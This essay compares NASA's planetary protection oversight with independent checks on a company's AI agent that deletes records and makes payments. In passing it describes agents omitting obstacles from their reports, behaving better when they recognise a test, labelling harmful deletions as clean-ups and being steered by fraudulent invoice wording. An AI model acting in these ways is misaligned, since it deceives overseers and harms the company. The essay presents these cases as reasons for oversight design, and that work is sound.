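NASA's planetary protection officer takes separate samples from spacecraft and cleanrooms instead of relying on a project's own spore counts. Projects must provide access and report anything unexpected. The company similarly needs a person or program with its own access to the database to check the agent's work, because the agent's account may leave out obstacles such as a missing file.

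Suppose ten of the month's 2,000 deletions were wrong. A checker who inspects 300 at random has about a 20% chance of missing all ten, while inspecting 600 reduces that chance to about 3%. Sampling can easily miss a single disastrous command, such as one that deletes the entire customer table, because it may be only one entry among the 2,000. The checker should also watch the total number of records and stop the agent if it suddenly falls. Each week, the checker should restore a few saved copies at random to confirm that they work.

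A company also has to test a new agent before trusting it with live data. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) warns that testing far more powerful systems for existential risks in real environments could itself cause irreversible harm. The company can test its agent on a copy of its database and a simulated bank, although an agent that recognises the simulation may behave better than it would in real use.

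The company also needs to measure from the start how much work the rules delay or prevent. For planetary protection, Locke and colleagues found cost estimates ranging from 3% to 14% of a Mars project's budget, and one person in the private sector put the figure as high as 40%. They concluded that the true cost may be unknowable because the work is so embedded in mission development. If the company records every delay, refusal and unfinished job, it can tell which rules obstruct more work than their protection justifies.

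### Put approval outside the project

Under an earlier NASA policy, the agency's planetary protection officer acted on behalf of the head of the Science Mission Directorate, which also ran the planetary missions. In 2017 NASA moved the office to its Office of Safety and Mission Assurance, which Catharine Conley, the officer at the time, called "an independent technical authority within NASA", according to Universe Today.

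In a briefing that May, NASA said it had left the role with the science directorate because all missions to planets had been science missions. But planetary protection concerned the whole agency. The officer also set requirements and verified that projects met them, which is the work of a technical authority. NASA's technical authorities provide an independent view of a project and approve exceptions to the requirements they are responsible for. NASA expected the move to strengthen the officer's role and make it more visible.

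The move did not separate all of the office's duties. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) found that the office formulated policy, implemented it and ensured compliance, and recommended that NASA bring back an independent advisory body. NASA replied in 2019 that it had completed the move and was consulting outside experts, but had not decided whether a formal committee was the best way to do so. Under the 2021 rules, the directorate responsible for a mission still assigns the mission's category, but the officer or, for some missions, the officer's superior must agree.

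The officer is independent of project managers but still works for the agency that flies the missions, and so is not independent of NASA's Administrator. In the directive Cowing reproduced, Isaacman ordered the officer to lead a review of the requirements, but he had already chosen the limit NASA would use in the meantime.

The company's approver should not report to the team that benefits when the agent finishes its jobs. If the company is large enough, someone other than the approver should write the rules. The approver also needs some protection after an unpopular refusal. In a job notice for its planetary protection officer, NASA offered a temporary promotion for three years, extendable by two, with a return to at least the previous grade afterwards. This limits what an officer can lose by refusing. But NASA could also make the promotion permanent without further competition, which gives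 the officer a reason to please whoever makes that decision.

The company can't have a person approve every job, because 400 jobs a day at five minutes each would take more than 33 hours of work a day. The approver can instead approve types of job in advance and individually examine only the jobs that change category or pay a new account. Six of these a day would take half an hour. To check that the approver reads these requests, the company could occasionally submit one that should be rejected.

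### Set a date for reviewing each restriction

NASA admitted in 2019 that for 30 years it had added requirements for planetary protection while dropping few or no outdated ones. Companies are likely to do the same, because every incident is a reason to add a rule and nobody gets much credit for removing one. An expiry date forces somebody to review a rule. NASA's rules for robotic missions took effect on 24 September 2021 and were set to expire five years later.

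A rule's expiry date may arrive before its replacement is ready. As of 25 March 2026, Benardini and colleagues aimed to have a draft revision ready for internal review in four to six months, which left little or no time to finish it before the existing rules expired. NASA had already cancelled a separate directive on crewed missions to Mars and planned to cover crews in the revision. To avoid a gap between rules, the company should keep each restriction in force until somebody has finished reviewing it.

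Relaxing a restriction should depend on evidence. COSPAR (2025) held back its changes for icy worlds until scientists had published and reviewed the relevant work and its panel had reached full consensus. For the agent, the evidence might be six months of independent checks with an error rate below an agreed limit. A change of model should restart the six months, because a newer model can be worse in some respects. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was worse at leaving users' data alone. NASA similarly requires missions that continue past their planned end or take on new objectives to show again that they comply, and it may give them a new category.

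Some things eventually stop needing protection. Benardini and colleagues consider the Moon's period of biological exploration over, and NASA no longer requires reports on the biological cleanliness of lunar missions. The company could stop protecting an invoice once nobody can demand it for an audit or a dispute. But if every new use of a record restarts its protection period, as every launch does for Mars, the company will never delete the records it keeps using.

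### Where the comparison fails

An agent may act a million times a year, while space agencies send only a few missions to Mars in a decade. The company therefore cannot apply COSPAR's proposed per-mission limit to each action. But with so many actions, the company can measure how often the agent makes ordinary mistakes, whereas nobody has measured how often an Earth microbe takes hold on Mars.

Backups make an even bigger difference. Mars can't be restored from a copy, but a company with separate, tested copies of its data can allow most deletions without much of the procedure described here. It still needs the procedure for publishing, payments and data created since the last copy. It should also have somebody other than the agent restore the data. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes an agent that lost track of the real state of its files. Vanlightly doubts that such an agent should attempt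 a repair, since it might do more damage.

Unlike microbes, fraudsters will look for weaknesses in the rules. Suppose one wording in 10,000 persuades the agent to pay the wrong account. Ordinary invoices will rarely contain it, but a fraudster who discovers it can put it in every invoice, so the agent's error rate on ordinary work no longer indicates the risk. The nearest parallel in space is the tardigrades carried on Beresheet without disclosure. When a payment is going to a new account, the person who phones the supplier should use a number the company already has, not the one on the invoice.

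An agent may also classify its own actions leniently. Planetary protection has a similar problem because a project proposes its own category, so NASA requires someone else to agree. But an agent could propose categories thousands of times a day, and it may sincerely describe a harmful deletion as a clean-up. A program should therefore ignore the agent's description and assign the category based on which tables and accounts the agent's credentials let it access. Engineers may still mislabel a table, but others can find and correct that mistake before the agent starts work.

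Finally, nobody knows whether there is life on Mars to protect, while a company can usually find out what a record is worth by asking its owner, checking when it was last opened and searching for other copies. It can then be strict about a few tables and relaxed about the rest. It can also define harm for itself, whereas the Outer Space Treaty leaves "harmful contamination" undefined, as NASA notes in text reproduced in *NASA Planetary Protection Handbook* (Cowing, 2026). The comparison with Mars is closest for data whose value nobody can judge yet, such as a research group's raw measurements. If the group's leader says that nobody needs them any more, that is only a guess about what later researchers will want to know, and storing them for another year may cost very little.
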